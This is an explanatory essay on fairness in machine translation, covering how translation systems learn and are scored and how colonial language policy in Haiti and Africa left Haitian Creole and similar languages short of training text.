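# Fairness in machine translation for low-resource languages and languages with a colonial history

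## How machine translation works and what a low-resource language is

Machine translation uses software to turn text in one language into text in another. It works best for languages with large amounts of digital text, such as English, Spanish and French, and far less well for most of the roughly 7,000 languages in use today. Fairness in machine translation concerns how its benefits and errors are distributed among speakers of different languages. Haitian Creole, for example, has about 13 million speakers, more than Danish and Finnish combined, but much less text for software to learn from. Creoles are full languages that grew out of contact between speakers of several languages, often under colonial slavery. Most of Haitian Creole's words come from French.

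The gap between languages is visible in hospital discharge instructions. Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, but written translation is harder to get, according to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*. Ready-made sheets cover common diagnoses but not instructions for an individual patient, such as a note to come to the eye clinic at 8 am on Thursday with records from another hospital. Many clinicians use machine translation for such notes to save time. In 2024 the journal *Pediatrics* published a test in which ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators each translated 20 standard discharge sheets into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. In Spanish, the two programs had a low rate of clinically significant errors, similar to the professionals' rate (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2024). In Haitian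 Creole, the error rates were 33.3 percent for ChatGPT, 23.3 percent for Google Translate and 8.3 percent for professionals (Medical Xpress, 2024). The academy linked the higher error rates to languages with a smaller digital footprint, which leaves less text for training.

### How translation systems learn

Modern systems learn from examples, the most valuable of which are sentences paired with their translations, called parallel text. Monolingual text, which has no translation, is much easier to find. The three generations of translation software differ mainly in how much of each they need.

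Statistical systems, the standard from the 1990s until the mid-2010s, translated a source sentence *s* by searching for the target sentence *t* with the highest value of P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*). They estimated P(*t*), the probability of *t* occurring in the target language, by counting which words follow which in monolingual text. In English, for example, "hot water" is far more common than "water hot". Estimating P(*s* | *t*), the probability of seeing *s* as the translation of *t*, required counts from parallel text.

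Parallel text pairs whole sentences, so the program has to work out which word matches which. Suppose it has two pairs, the Haitian phrase *bwè dlo* with "drink water" and *dlo cho* with "hot water". It starts by treating every match inside a pair as equally likely. On the first count, "water" has occurred alongside *dlo* twice, *bwè* once and *cho* once, so *dlo* gets a probability of 1/2 as the match for "water" and the other two get 1/4 each. The program then counts again with those probabilities as weights. The probability for *dlo* rises to 3/5, because "drink" is now a likelier match for *bwè* than "water" is, and "hot" is a likelier match for *cho*. Over many rounds and many sentences, the right matches end up with the highest probabilities. The program can't translate a word that never occurs in the parallel text, however much monolingual text exists.

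Neural systems replaced the tables of counts with a single network. The software first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads or writes as one unit. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each source token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. The other part, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence *x* and the output so far, so the probability of a whole translation *y* is a product:

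P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the human translations in the parallel text as probable as possible. This basic method uses only parallel text, but back-translation can add monolingual text by machine-translating it to create extra training pairs.

A single neural network can also translate between many languages. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained at Meta to translate among 202 languages. A tag on the input identifies the source language, and a tag on the output identifies the target. Because all the languages share one network, what it learns from a language with plenty of text can help it translate a related language with little. Engineers call this transfer, and it matters a great deal for small languages.

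Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are first trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it monolingual. A user then asks for a translation in ordinary words, naming the two languages. This procedure doesn't formally require parallel text, but web text contains many passages next to their translations. *Kreyòl-MT* (Shurtz, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) notes that some researchers suspect these passages account for much of the models' skill in the larger languages.

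Developers can also adapt a general model to translation. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) continued training Meta's Llama 3 on a mixture of monolingual and translated text. The monolingual text came to about 25 million sentences in more than 2,000 languages, with a cap of 50,000 documents per language. The rest included some 600 million sentences of Bible translation in about 1,600 languages, roughly 2 billion dictionary entries and about 135 million back-translated sentences. They then trained the model further on translation examples. This approach relies more on monolingual text than older systems did, which helps languages that have an active web presence but few translators. It helps much less where both monolingual and translated text are scarce.

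### When a language counts as low-resource

Researchers usually call a language with little training text "low-resource", but they use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language technology and found the label on 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers closely and found definitions based on politics and money, the supply of speakers and experts, data and tools, and how far a community controls what others build for it. Data was the most common criterion, but it can hide large differences between languages. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, is in the same data class as Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000 speakers.

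Translation researchers normally measure resources by the number of sentence pairs, so the label "low-resource" applies to a pair of languages. As *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021) explains, a language with abundant monolingual text still counts as low-resource when paired with a language it shares few translations with. By 2020 the usual threshold was 1 million training pairs, according to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). At the field's main annual competition, the low-resource tasks of 2018 and 2019 ranged from 880,000 pairs for Estonian and English down to 170,000 for Gujarati and English, according to *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022). The same book cautions that raw counts are misleading for languages that express much of their grammar through word endings. These languages have more word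 forms, so each form appears less often and the system needs more pairs to reach the same quality.

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues adopted the million-pair threshold, classing a language as low-resource if it had fewer than 1 million publicly available sentence pairs with the other languages in their set, after removing duplicates. Counting pairs with languages other than English matters for much of Africa, where translations may pair a local language with French. By this rule, 150 of their languages were low-resource, including Haitian Creole, while Spanish, Danish and Finnish were high-resource.

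Alastruey and colleagues use finer classes. They call a language high-resource if it has more than 50 million pairs, mid-resource from 1 million to 50 million, low-resource from 40,000 to 1 million, extremely low-resource from 1,000 to 40,000, and "zero" resource below 1,000. Some evidence supports the thresholds at 1 million and 40,000. When the team plotted translation quality on Bible text in 1,560 languages against the number of pairs, quality shifted clearly at about 1 million pairs and again at about 40,000, which is roughly one Bible plus one other source. Some languages with under 1,000 pairs still translated well, probably because they closely resemble a larger language. A few with over a million translated badly, and the team suspected poor or narrow text, or a script that the model splits awkwardly into tokens.

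Other studies classify languages by their share of text on the web. Costa-jussà and colleagues cite a survey in which 63.7 percent of websites were in English and 6.8 percent were in Russian, the next most common language. Haitian Creole's share, like that of nearly every language, rounds to zero. A looser convention, which Massoud and Ahmadi describe, counts a language as low-resource only if it is outside the roughly 100 that mainstream web crawls and services such as Google Translate support. Google Translate supports Haitian Creole, so the language is not low-resource by that convention.

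Even with one set of cut-offs, a language's class depends on which text is counted. Shurtz and colleagues gathered 6,023,034 Haitian Creole sentences with translations, enough for the mid-resource class. The largest earlier collection, with 4,256,455 sentences, was the training set from *No Language Left Behind*, which had classed the language as low-resource. The project based that label on text that was already public, then mined the web for more. Shurtz and colleagues left this set out of their own training, along with those for four other Creole languages, because of its size and poor quality. About 450,000 pairs remained for all their languages together, which puts Haitian Creole back below the one-million cut-off.

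| Rule | Class of Haitian Creole |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 million public pairs in 2022 (Costa-jussà and colleagues) | Low |
| Cut-offs of Alastruey and colleagues, all the text that Shurtz and colleagues collected | Mid |
| Same cut-offs, only the text that Shurtz and colleagues kept for training | Low |
| Share of websites | Low |
| Outside mainstream crawls and Google Translate | Not low-resource |

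The lower resource class seems the better description. Alastruey and colleagues plotted translation quality against the amount of text from primary sources, leaving out mined and machine-made pairs, so an equal count made up largely of mined text is not evidence of the same quality.

### How researchers score a translation

Human judges rate machine translations on adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning they keep, and fluency, which is how natural and grammatical they are. This takes time and requires bilingual readers, so most studies rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores compare the output with a human translation, called the reference translation.

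BLEU counts how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalizes output that is too short. chrF similarly counts sequences of one to six characters, but it also checks how much of the reference the output has captured. It gives partial credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending. Both scores usually run from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural model trained on human ratings to predict how a new translation would be rated. LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and estimates how close two sentences are in meaning, even across languages, by measuring how closely their vectors point in the same direction. Shurtz and colleagues chose chrF for their Creole systems because it tracks human judgment better than BLEU and because COMET lacks support for low-resource languages.

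Alastruey and colleagues' guide for human raters includes the phrase "Two rooms for three people" mistranslated into Spanish as *Tres habitaciones para dos personas* (three rooms for two people). On the guide's scale for meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully equivalent), this translation gets a 2 because the swapped numbers change what the customer is asking for. A correct reference translation is *Dos habitaciones para tres personas*. Ignoring capital letters, all five words of the output occur in the reference, but only one of its four two-word sequences does (*habitaciones para*), and none of the longer ones, so standard BLEU for this single sentence is 0. chrF is about 81, so the same mistake looks mild by chrF, serious on the human scale and total by BLEU.

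In practice, researchers compute BLEU over hundreds of sentences at a time, and the score depends heavily on the kind of text. Shurtz and colleagues note that one Haitian Creole system, trained mostly on religious text, scored 68.0 on religious sentences and 14.7 on sentences in the style of Wikipedia. A hospital that saw only the higher score would badly overestimate the system's quality.

### Four meanings of fairness

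In its simplest sense, "fair" means equal coverage, so a system should offer every language, whatever the quality of the translations. Coverage has some value in itself. When Costa-jussà and colleagues interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, a few said that inclusion in commercial services made them feel seen. Coverage is also easy to count, which may be why developers like to announce it.

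Equal quality is a stricter standard than coverage because it requires translations into and out of each language to be about as good as those for the largest languages. One commercial system covers Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, but a speaker told the same interviewers that correcting its output took longer than translating by hand. *Omnilingual MT* shows the same gap at a larger scale. It offers more than 1,600 languages but, by its makers' estimate, understands just over 400 of them sufficiently well.

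Equal risk of harm concerns what errors do to people, which can differ between systems of the same average quality. Two systems might get the same mean score even though one misplaces adjectives and the other gets doses wrong, and a wrong dose is more dangerous to a parent who cannot check it against the English. Google Translate covered both Spanish and Haitian Creole on the discharge sheets, but a Haitian family faced a greater chance of a serious mistake. Concern about harm can also be a reason not to cover a language. Costa-jussà and colleagues deliberately made coverage less equal by leaving out languages with extremely few speakers, because they had no plan for studying what those communities needed or what risks the system might bring them.

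The fourth meaning of fairness is having a say in how the system is built. This covers who decides which languages come first, what text goes into training and whether a community wants the product at all. Interviews give speakers only a weak say. Most of the 44 speakers were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, about a third worked in technology, and Meta's team still drew up the list of languages. Shurtz and colleagues acknowledge that some Creole speakers may object to machine translation itself because it draws attention to differences from European languages that still carry a stigma.

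Giving communities more say has drawbacks that developers do not always want to accept. Nigatu and colleagues describe a speech project in Kanien'kéha, the language of the Mohawk people, that had 24 hours of recordings. Community members told the researchers it would be inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died. The researchers complied, and the finished collection came to 3.46 hours. This was fair in terms of community control, but it left much less material for building a good system.

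## Colonial language policy and written text in Haitian Creole

Haitian Creole began in a colony where almost none of its speakers had the chance to learn to write. France gained formal control of Saint-Domingue, the western part of Hispaniola, in 1697, as its planters were turning to sugar. Over the next century, slave traders brought an estimated 800,000 West Africans to the colony. Many spoke Gbe languages such as Fongbe, from what is now Benin, while other captives spoke Bantu languages from Central Africa. They lacked a common language, so they learned what French they could from the settlers and from one another. By one estimate, Creole took shape between 1680 and 1740, and people of every class eventually spoke it. The colonists never built a school for the people they enslaved, and the few people who wrote Creole used French spelling.

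### French as the language of state after 1804

The revolution that made Haiti independent in 1804 ended slavery and French rule, but French remained the language of government. DeGraff, Frager and Miller (2022), in *Language Policy in Haitian Education*, name only a few members of the elite who supported Creole. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the first head of state, insisted that local people address him in their own language. General Étienne Gérin wanted primary schools to teach in Creole and wrote a grammar book for them, but his proposal was not adopted. After Dessalines's assassination in 1806, the country split in two. Henry Christophe, who ruled the north, favored English in schools, and Alexandre Pétion, who ruled the south, favored French. Pétion's successor reunited the country in 1820 and made French the language of education everywhere.

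Officials then ignored Creole when they wrote school policy. An 1820 law required pupils entering public high school to read, write and understand grammar, but didn't specify a language. In 1822, after Haiti took over the Spanish-speaking east of the island, a government commission argued that all Haitians had to speak the same language and asked for French teachers for the east. Most people in the west didn't speak French either. In 1860, the education minister François-Elie Dubois acknowledged that primary schools gave children "a few notions" of French, and said only the most gifted deserved to go further. He had recently sent three such children to high school at public expense.

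James Weldon Johnson, an American writer and civil rights activist, described the result in 1920, during the United States occupation of 1915 to 1934. He estimated that 500,000 Haitians spoke French and more than 2 million spoke only Creole. Those who spoke only Creole had no books and could not read the newspapers. Their children studied French for a few years but never used it in daily life. Johnson's figure for French speakers, about a fifth of the population, was probably too high, since later estimates range from about 3 to 10 percent.

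Until the American occupation, French was the language of courts and ministries only by custom. The 1918 constitution made it official and obligatory in administrative and judicial matters. Govain (2014), in *L'état des lieux du créole dans les établissements scolaires en Haïti*, finds it paradoxical that this happened under American rule. DeGraff and colleagues explain it as an attempt to win over the elite, who feared that English would replace French. François Duvalier, who became president in 1957, later required French in every work contract, including those of rural laborers who could not read it. For more than 150 years, Haiti produced its laws, judgments and contracts in French, and these are among the texts that a state produces in bulk.

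### Creole as "broken French"

The common belief that Creole was a damaged form of French made this policy look reasonable, since it implied that schools could simply correct the language and did not need textbooks in it. Pierre Larousse's dictionary of 1869 defined *créole* as "corrupted French", and in 1934 the Haitian diplomat Dantès Bellegarde called the language a simple patois of French words with altered sounds or meanings. Bellegarde's description leaves out the grammar. "She was telling me" is *elle me disait* in French, where the object comes before the verb and the verb's ending marks the past. In Creole it is *li te di m*, where the separate word *te* marks the past, the verb keeps its form and the object comes last. Even shared words can mislead, since French *fréquent* means "frequent" but Creole *frekan* means "insolent".

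Linguists disagree about whether creoles are a distinct type of language. In *Linguists' most dangerous myth* (2005), Michel DeGraff, a Haitian linguist at MIT, argued that they are not. DeGraff calls the belief that creoles are exceptional as a class in their origins or structure "Creole exceptionalism", and connects it with the claim that creoles handicap their speakers. In DeGraff's account, adults in the colonies learned the European language imperfectly, as adults usually do, and lost some of its harder features. New grammars then grew out of the varied speech that people heard around them. A summary of this theory, reproduced in Language Log's *No creoles?*, compares the creation of Haitian Creole with ordinary changes in the history of French and English.

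In *The Creole Debate* (2018), McWhorter defends the older view that creoles began with a break in transmission, when people rebuilt a full language from a much reduced one. The main example in the book's introduction is a sentence from Sranan, a creole of Suriname with mostly English words: *A hondiman no ben e bai wan oso gi mi*, "The hunter was not buying a house for me." Sranan's creators did not take up the English endings *-ed* and *-ing*, the words "the" and "a", or "not" after the verb. These are all frequent in English, and McWhorter knows of no nonstandard dialect that has lost them. The creators also did not simply borrow the replacements from Fongbe, the African language that most of them spoke. Fongbe has no past marker, and Sranan's *ben* comes from English "been". McWhorter concludes that they started with simplified English and simplified Fongbe, then built a new grammar out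 of both.

McWhorter also made the stronger claim, quoted by Seuren (2001), that if all languages were ranked by complexity, those at the simplest end would all be creoles. Seuren points out that other creoles could still be as complex as any language. The Sranan example is good evidence that English did not reach Sranan's first speakers intact, and it is hard to explain as a plain mixture of two grammars. It is weaker evidence about Haitian Creole, which formed in another colony from another European language, and a single example sentence is not enough to support a claim about creoles in general.

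The quarrel has been unusually personal because the two sides are partly arguing about different things. DeGraff is concerned with the theory's effects on creole speakers, including its use against teaching in their languages. McWhorter complains that this moral argument leads linguists to accept a claim that the data do not support. Bickerton, in *Reconsidering Creole exceptionalism*, similarly accused DeGraff of attributing colleagues' views to racial prejudice. But McWhorter's theory, even if correct, gives no reason to keep creoles out of schools. A language that began with a break in transmission can still be used to teach physics, and children still learn best in a language they understand. Neither side's account supports treating Creole as incorrect French, in a classroom or in a translation system.

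### Finding a standard spelling

Haitians needed to agree on a spelling for Creole before anyone could print schoolbooks in it on a large scale. In the early 1940s Ormonde McConnell, an Irish Methodist pastor, devised a phonetic spelling with help from the American literacy specialist Frank Laubach. McConnell wanted poor Haitians to read the gospel in their own language. Many educated Haitians found the system too "Anglo-American" and preferred a spelling closer to French, which they saw as a first step toward learning French.

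The dispute soon interfered with teaching. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, chose the Marbial Valley in the southeast for its first pilot project in basic education, with lessons in Creole and French to follow. Arguments with the elite, ostensibly about spelling, hampered the project, and it closed after a few years without settling the dispute. Charles-Fernand Pressoir and Lélio Faublas proposed a second spelling system in 1950, which the state literacy office later used. The National Pedagogical Institute adopted a third in 1975, and Haitians still use it.

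Sources differ on when this last system became official. Valdman's *L'Akademi Kreyòl Ayisyen et la standardisation du créole haïtien* (2015) gives 1979, but Govain cites a presidential decree of 31 January 1980. The later date is more likely because Tourneux's *Un quart de siècle de lexicographie du créole haïtien (1975-2000)* also mentions education ministry notices of 22 and 31 January 1980.

Because of the long argument over spelling, existing Creole texts spell some words differently. One of the first novels in Creole, Émile Célestin-Mégie's *Lanmou pa gin bariè* ("Love has no barriers"), was published in 1975. The last two words of its title are now spelled *gen baryè*, so two of the four words would be unfamiliar to software trained only on current spelling. Writers also vary within the official system. "Why" can be *pou ki sa* or *poukisa*, and the pronoun *li* ("he", "she" or "it")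 often shortens to *l*. Valdman compared two pieces in a 2004 issue of the Catholic monthly *Bon Nouvèl*. Where either form was possible, an essay on language and identity used the full form all seven times, and a joke used the short form all four times. Readers barely notice such differences, but the variation leaves software with fewer examples of each form.

Valdman considers Haitian Creole the most standardized of all creoles. Its early religious writers quickly adopted the speech of people around Port-au-Prince who knew only Creole, rather than the more French-sounding variety of the bilingual minority. As a result, written Creole is fairly close to what most Haitians speak.

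### Schooling in a language that most children do not speak

Haiti's parliament first allowed Creole in schools in 1979, as a subject and as a language of instruction. Govain dates the law to 28 September, but Tourneux gives 18 September, as do DeGraff and colleagues. In March 1982 the education minister, Joseph Bernard, issued a decree that made Creole a language of instruction for the first ten years of school, with French added in the sixth. Bernard argued that children would learn French better if they could already read and write in Creole. The reform had powerful opponents, including the wife of the dictator Jean-Claude Duvalier. Bernard lost his post that July, and the government suspended the reform.

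Later ministers kept praising Bernard's reform but planned something quite different. The table compares the decree with two more recent plans that DeGraff and colleagues describe.

| School year | Decree of 1982 | Curriculum plan of 2021 | Revised draft of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Creole | Creole | Creole |
| 3–4 | Creole | Creole and French | Creole and French |
| 5 | Creole | French | Creole and French |
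| 6–10 | Creole and French | French | Creole and French |

Under the 2021 plan, pupils in years 7 to 9 would have heard Creole for two hours of a 28-hour week. DeGraff and colleagues say that officials and scholars have repeatedly misdescribed the 1982 reform. Govain's article, for example, describes it as limiting teaching in Creole to the first four years. This mistake comes from a 1982 government planning document, which ministers who wanted less Creole could use for support. Govain quotes both that document and the decree itself, which keeps Creole throughout.

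The 2021 plan also aimed for pupils to use French and Creole with equal ease, which few of their teachers can do. Most of the 367 participants tested by a French-language training program were below an intermediate level, although they were better qualified than the average Haitian teacher. The program then devoted half its materials to French, and fewer than half the participants passed an intermediate exam at the end. In a ministry survey, teachers reported using mostly French with their pupils even though they thought the pupils learned better in Creole. Teachers who struggle in French have pupils memorize texts, which gives the children little practice in composing their own.

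These policies came to matter more as schools expanded. The share of school-age children enrolled rose from 22 percent in 1990 to 88 percent in 2011, so many more Haitians now learn to write than in Johnson's day. But they do most of their writing in French, and according to DeGraff and colleagues, most graduates read and write Creole less well than French. Creole is a compulsory subject in the national exams after years 6 and 9, but some schools have taught little or none. In a survey presented in 1999, 19 of 214 primary schools offered no Creole lessons, and 14 of those 19 were among the 44 surveyed in the department that includes Port-au-Prince. Govain found one private school in the capital that taught no Creole except a short course before the exams.

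Resistance has come from ordinary families as well as the elite. Govain reports that many parents, teachers and school heads opposed the 1979 reform. Their opposition is understandable, since official jobs and higher education in Haiti require French. Haitians who want Creole to have a larger role also disagree among themselves. DeGraff, a founding member of the Creole Academy, is a campaigner as well as a historian of the policy. The linguist Robert Berrouët-Oriol, writing on the Caribbean website Potomitan, accuses DeGraff of making a fetish of Creole and defends the equal legal status of the two languages.

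### What reached print and the web

For most of Haiti's history, people who could read Creole had little to read in it. Literacy programs helped raise the national literacy rate from 10 percent to 20 percent by 1971, but the shortage of books led some people to question the point of learning to read Creole. Publishers also had few customers. Poets had written in Creole since the nineteenth century, but the first novels appeared only in 1975. Frankétienne, who wrote one of them, *Dézafi*, told Valdman a few years later that such books were really for readers who also knew French.

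The written record is still larger than the phrase "unwritten language" suggests. Potomitan's *Creole Month Celebration* describes a bibliography with 334 entries for education and literacy, 230 for folktales and other stories, and 108 for novels and short stories, but only 52 for health and hygiene. The list includes works about Creole as well as works in it, so there is less usable text than these numbers imply. In 2015, Valdman counted about twenty bilingual dictionaries, most of them for English speakers, and only two that defined Creole words in Creole. *Bon Nouvèl* was then the only periodical written entirely in standard Creole.

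DeGraff and Stump (2018), in *Kreyòl, pedagogy, and technology for opening up quality education in Haiti*, observe that Creole is mostly absent from the formal documents that create and transmit knowledge. *Haitian Creole a challenge for education* argues that two centuries of exclusion also held back the growth of Creole's vocabulary and its ways of organizing written argument. A system trained on folktales and sermons would therefore have few examples of the language needed to translate a medical leaflet or a court form.

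The constitution of 29 March 1987 made Creole an official language alongside French, and Article 40 required the state to publish laws, decrees and treaties in both. Obeying that article would have produced a growing public collection of official parallel text. The European Union has done this for Danish and Finnish, which helps explain why both are high-resource. Haiti's governments ignored the requirement, and DeGraff and colleagues found in 2022 that state websites and policy documents were still almost entirely in French. French therefore dominates Haitian text online, as it does in print, because the institutions with the most to publish had never worked in Creole.

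The same constitution called for a Creole academy to standardize the language and promote its development. Twenty-seven years later, on 7 April 2014, parliament's law creating the academy appeared in the official gazette, and the first members took their seats that December. In 2015 the academy signed an agreement with the education ministry to extend Creole to textbooks, state exams and the ministry's own communications. The minister lost his post the following March, and his successors did not carry out the agreement. Berrouët-Oriol calls the academy puny and almost inaudible.

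### Missions and schools in two African colonies

Britain and France set different school policies across much of Africa, more than a century after Haiti became independent. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, Protestant missionaries began working in local languages before Britain controlled the whole territory. The Basel Mission, a Swiss and German society, published the complete Bible in Twi in 1871, a grammar in 1875 and a dictionary in 1881. Britain left much of the schooling to missions and paid them grants. From 1925, children learned in a Ghanaian language for their first three years and then moved to English. This was partly to save money, and people still needed English to enter the civil service and the higher courts.

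Colonial schooling in Senegal also began with a local language. In 1817 Jean Dard, a French teacher, opened a school in Saint-Louis that taught children to read Wolof before French, but the authorities soon abandoned the method. France withdrew support from Catholic mission schools in the early 1900s, and a 1924 order for all of French West Africa made French the only classroom language and forbade teachers to use local languages with pupils. Outside the colonial schools, Muslim scholars and poets had developed a written tradition for Wolof in Arabic script. Wolof got an official spelling in Latin letters only in 1971, a century after the Twi Bible.

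The difference was not due to the colonial powers alone. Most Senegalese were Muslims, so Protestant missions had fewer prospective readers there than in the southern Gold Coast, whatever France allowed. Twi had an early start, but both Twi and Wolof are low-resource today. Comparing two colonies cannot show how much colonial policy matters once wealth and number of speakers are taken into account. The Gold Coast's policy did leave behind a standard spelling, a set of school readers and a Bible. Beyond the first years of school, Ghana's official writing was in English, much as Haiti's was in French.

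### Why scripture is often the largest text

Missionaries had a reason to write in languages that governments and commercial publishers ignored. Protestants in particular believed that people should read the Bible for themselves, in a language they understood, and Bible societies paid for translations that would never have made a profit. A mission typically chose a spelling, taught people to read it, and then printed scripture for them. McConnell took the first steps of this process in Haiti. The Anglican pastor Roger Désir translated both Testaments. Church writers also founded the first Creole monthlies. Carrié Paultre, an agricultural engineer, started the Protestant *Boukan*, and the Belgian priest Joris Ceuppens started *Bon Nouvèl*.

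The Protestant Bible has about 31,000 verses, and translators are expected to finish it. A health campaign may need only a leaflet, and a school only a few reading books. In a language with no newspapers, laws or novels, one complete Bible can easily be longer than everything else in print combined. Missions then reprinted and revised it, and later put it online, while many locally printed books went out of circulation.

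The Bible is also useful for translation software because every verse has a number. A program can pair a verse in Creole with the same verse in English, French or Twi without having to work out which sentences match.

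## Whether colonial history, wealth or number of speakers explains the gap

Colonial rule is one explanation for the shortage of text in languages such as Haitian Creole. Many countries kept a European language for official business after independence. According to *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), that language often became the main or only way into courts, legislatures, schools and formal jobs, even where most people did not speak it. People then had fewer reasons to write in their own languages. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) says colonialism also led many speakers to think of their languages as inferior. But it lists colonialism as one of several causes, alongside weak language policies and a lack of government support.

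The gap may exist because developers favor languages with many speakers, or languages whose speakers have more money to spend, rather than because of colonial history. The three explanations are hard to separate because colonial rule also affected how rich countries became and how many people still speak each language.

### Sorting languages by their data

The best-known classification of languages by their data comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes based on each language's number of Wikipedia pages, as a measure of raw text, and its number of entries in two catalogs of labeled datasets, which people have annotated for training or testing software.

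| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labeled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A few labeled datasets | Maltese, Amharic, Zulu | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Plenty of raw text, too little labeled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
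| 4 | Much raw text, less labeled data than class 5 | Vietnamese, Hungarian | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The higher classes have far more speakers per language, so the number of speakers matters, but it does not determine a language's class by itself. Amharic, with 22 million speakers by the study's count, is in the same class as Maltese, which has about half a million.

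The classes also depend on where researchers store their data. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) repeated the classification with datasets from Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. This moved 87 languages to a different class, 84 of them upward. Welsh rose from class 1 to class 3, and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4. The original list had Sri Lanka's largest language twice, as "Sinhala" in class 0 and as "Sinhalese" in class 1.

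### Scoring usefulness across languages

Counting datasets does not show how well the technology works. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) devised a score for how much a technology helps the world's speakers as a whole. They started with the technology's usefulness in each language *l*, which they called its utility:

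*u*ₗ = performance in *l* ÷ best possible performance

For translation, they divided the BLEU score by 70, the highest score they found in published research. That score came from translation between Serbian and Croatian, which are nearly the same language, so it is a hard standard for most other pairs to meet.

They then gave each language a weight based on its number of speakers, *n*ₗ:

*d*ₗ = *n*ₗ^τ ÷ (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

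The exponent τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how much the number of speakers counts. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, so a language with a hundred times the speakers gets a hundred times the weight. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, whatever its size. The overall score *M* multiplies each language's usefulness by its weight and adds up the results:

*M* = sum of *d*ₗ × *u*ₗ

Suppose the world has only two languages. The larger has 100 million speakers and a BLEU score of 42, for a usefulness of 0.6. The smaller has 1 million speakers and a BLEU score of 7, for a usefulness of 0.1.

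| τ | Weight of larger language | Weight of smaller language | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.555 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.350 |

The choice of τ also determines which improvement raises the overall score more. Raising the smaller language to 0.6 would greatly improve translation for a million people, but at τ = 1 it adds only 0.005 to the overall score, half as much as raising the larger language from 0.60 to 0.61. At τ = 0, the smaller language's improvement adds fifty times as much as the larger one's. The right τ depends on whether fairness is owed to individual speakers or to language communities, which data cannot settle.

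Blasi and colleagues applied the formula to more than 500 results from translation competitions and more than 50 other studies. Translation into English scored 0.27 when each speaker counted equally. When each language counted equally, it scored around 0.005, because published results covered only 101 of about 6,500 languages and the rest counted as zero. Some of the missing languages may have had commercial systems with no published scores. The ranking of priorities also changed with τ. When each speaker counted equally, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked highest, although software already served them fairly well. Balancing speakers and languages favored large, neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

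### Speakers against wealth

The same study searched more than 60,000 papers on language technology for mentions of each language. It then compared how well two measures predicted the number of papers on a language: its number of speakers and their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. GDP was the better predictor. In translation research, for example, Blasi and colleagues counted two studies of translation from Bengali into English and none from English into Bengali. For German, which has far fewer speakers, they counted 25 into English and 33 from English.

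The number of speakers was still a good predictor. On the study's measure of accuracy, speaker numbers alone gave about 84 percent of the improvement that GDP gave over a model with neither. This is partly because the study calculated a language's GDP by multiplying its number of speakers by the average output per person in their country. For example, the 1.7 million speakers of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language, make up about 1.3 percent of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl received 1.3 percent of Mexico's GDP. GDP's greater accuracy means that, of two languages with equal numbers of speakers, the one in the richer country tends to get more research. It doesn't show how much speakers' own incomes matter, because the calculation uses national averages and Nahuatl speakers, for instance, are poorer than the average Mexican.

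Other researchers have found a similar pattern in three comparisons, none of which measured translation quality. In *Dataset Geography* (2021), GDP was the best single predictor of which populations the datasets represented, and adding population size made the prediction worse. *TiEBe* (2025) tested what language models know about notable events. Accuracy in each region's own language had a correlation of 0.77 with GDP and only a weak one with population. Ranathunga and de Silva found a moderate correlation of 0.56 between a language's GDP and its number of Wikipedia articles, which leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

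Wealth may matter less for the strongest commercial models. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on word games, negotiation and other dialogue tasks in 30 languages. All seven models that anyone can download scored higher in languages with more economic weight, though the link was statistically significant for only two. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed almost no link. However, all 30 are official national languages and most are European, so the result may not hold for languages with much less support.

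### A survey of 6,003 languages

The broadest recent study is *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, by Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026). They counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, using archived copies of the site from 2020 to 2025. A listing shows that somebody worked on a language but doesn't show how well the model works. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom gained about four.

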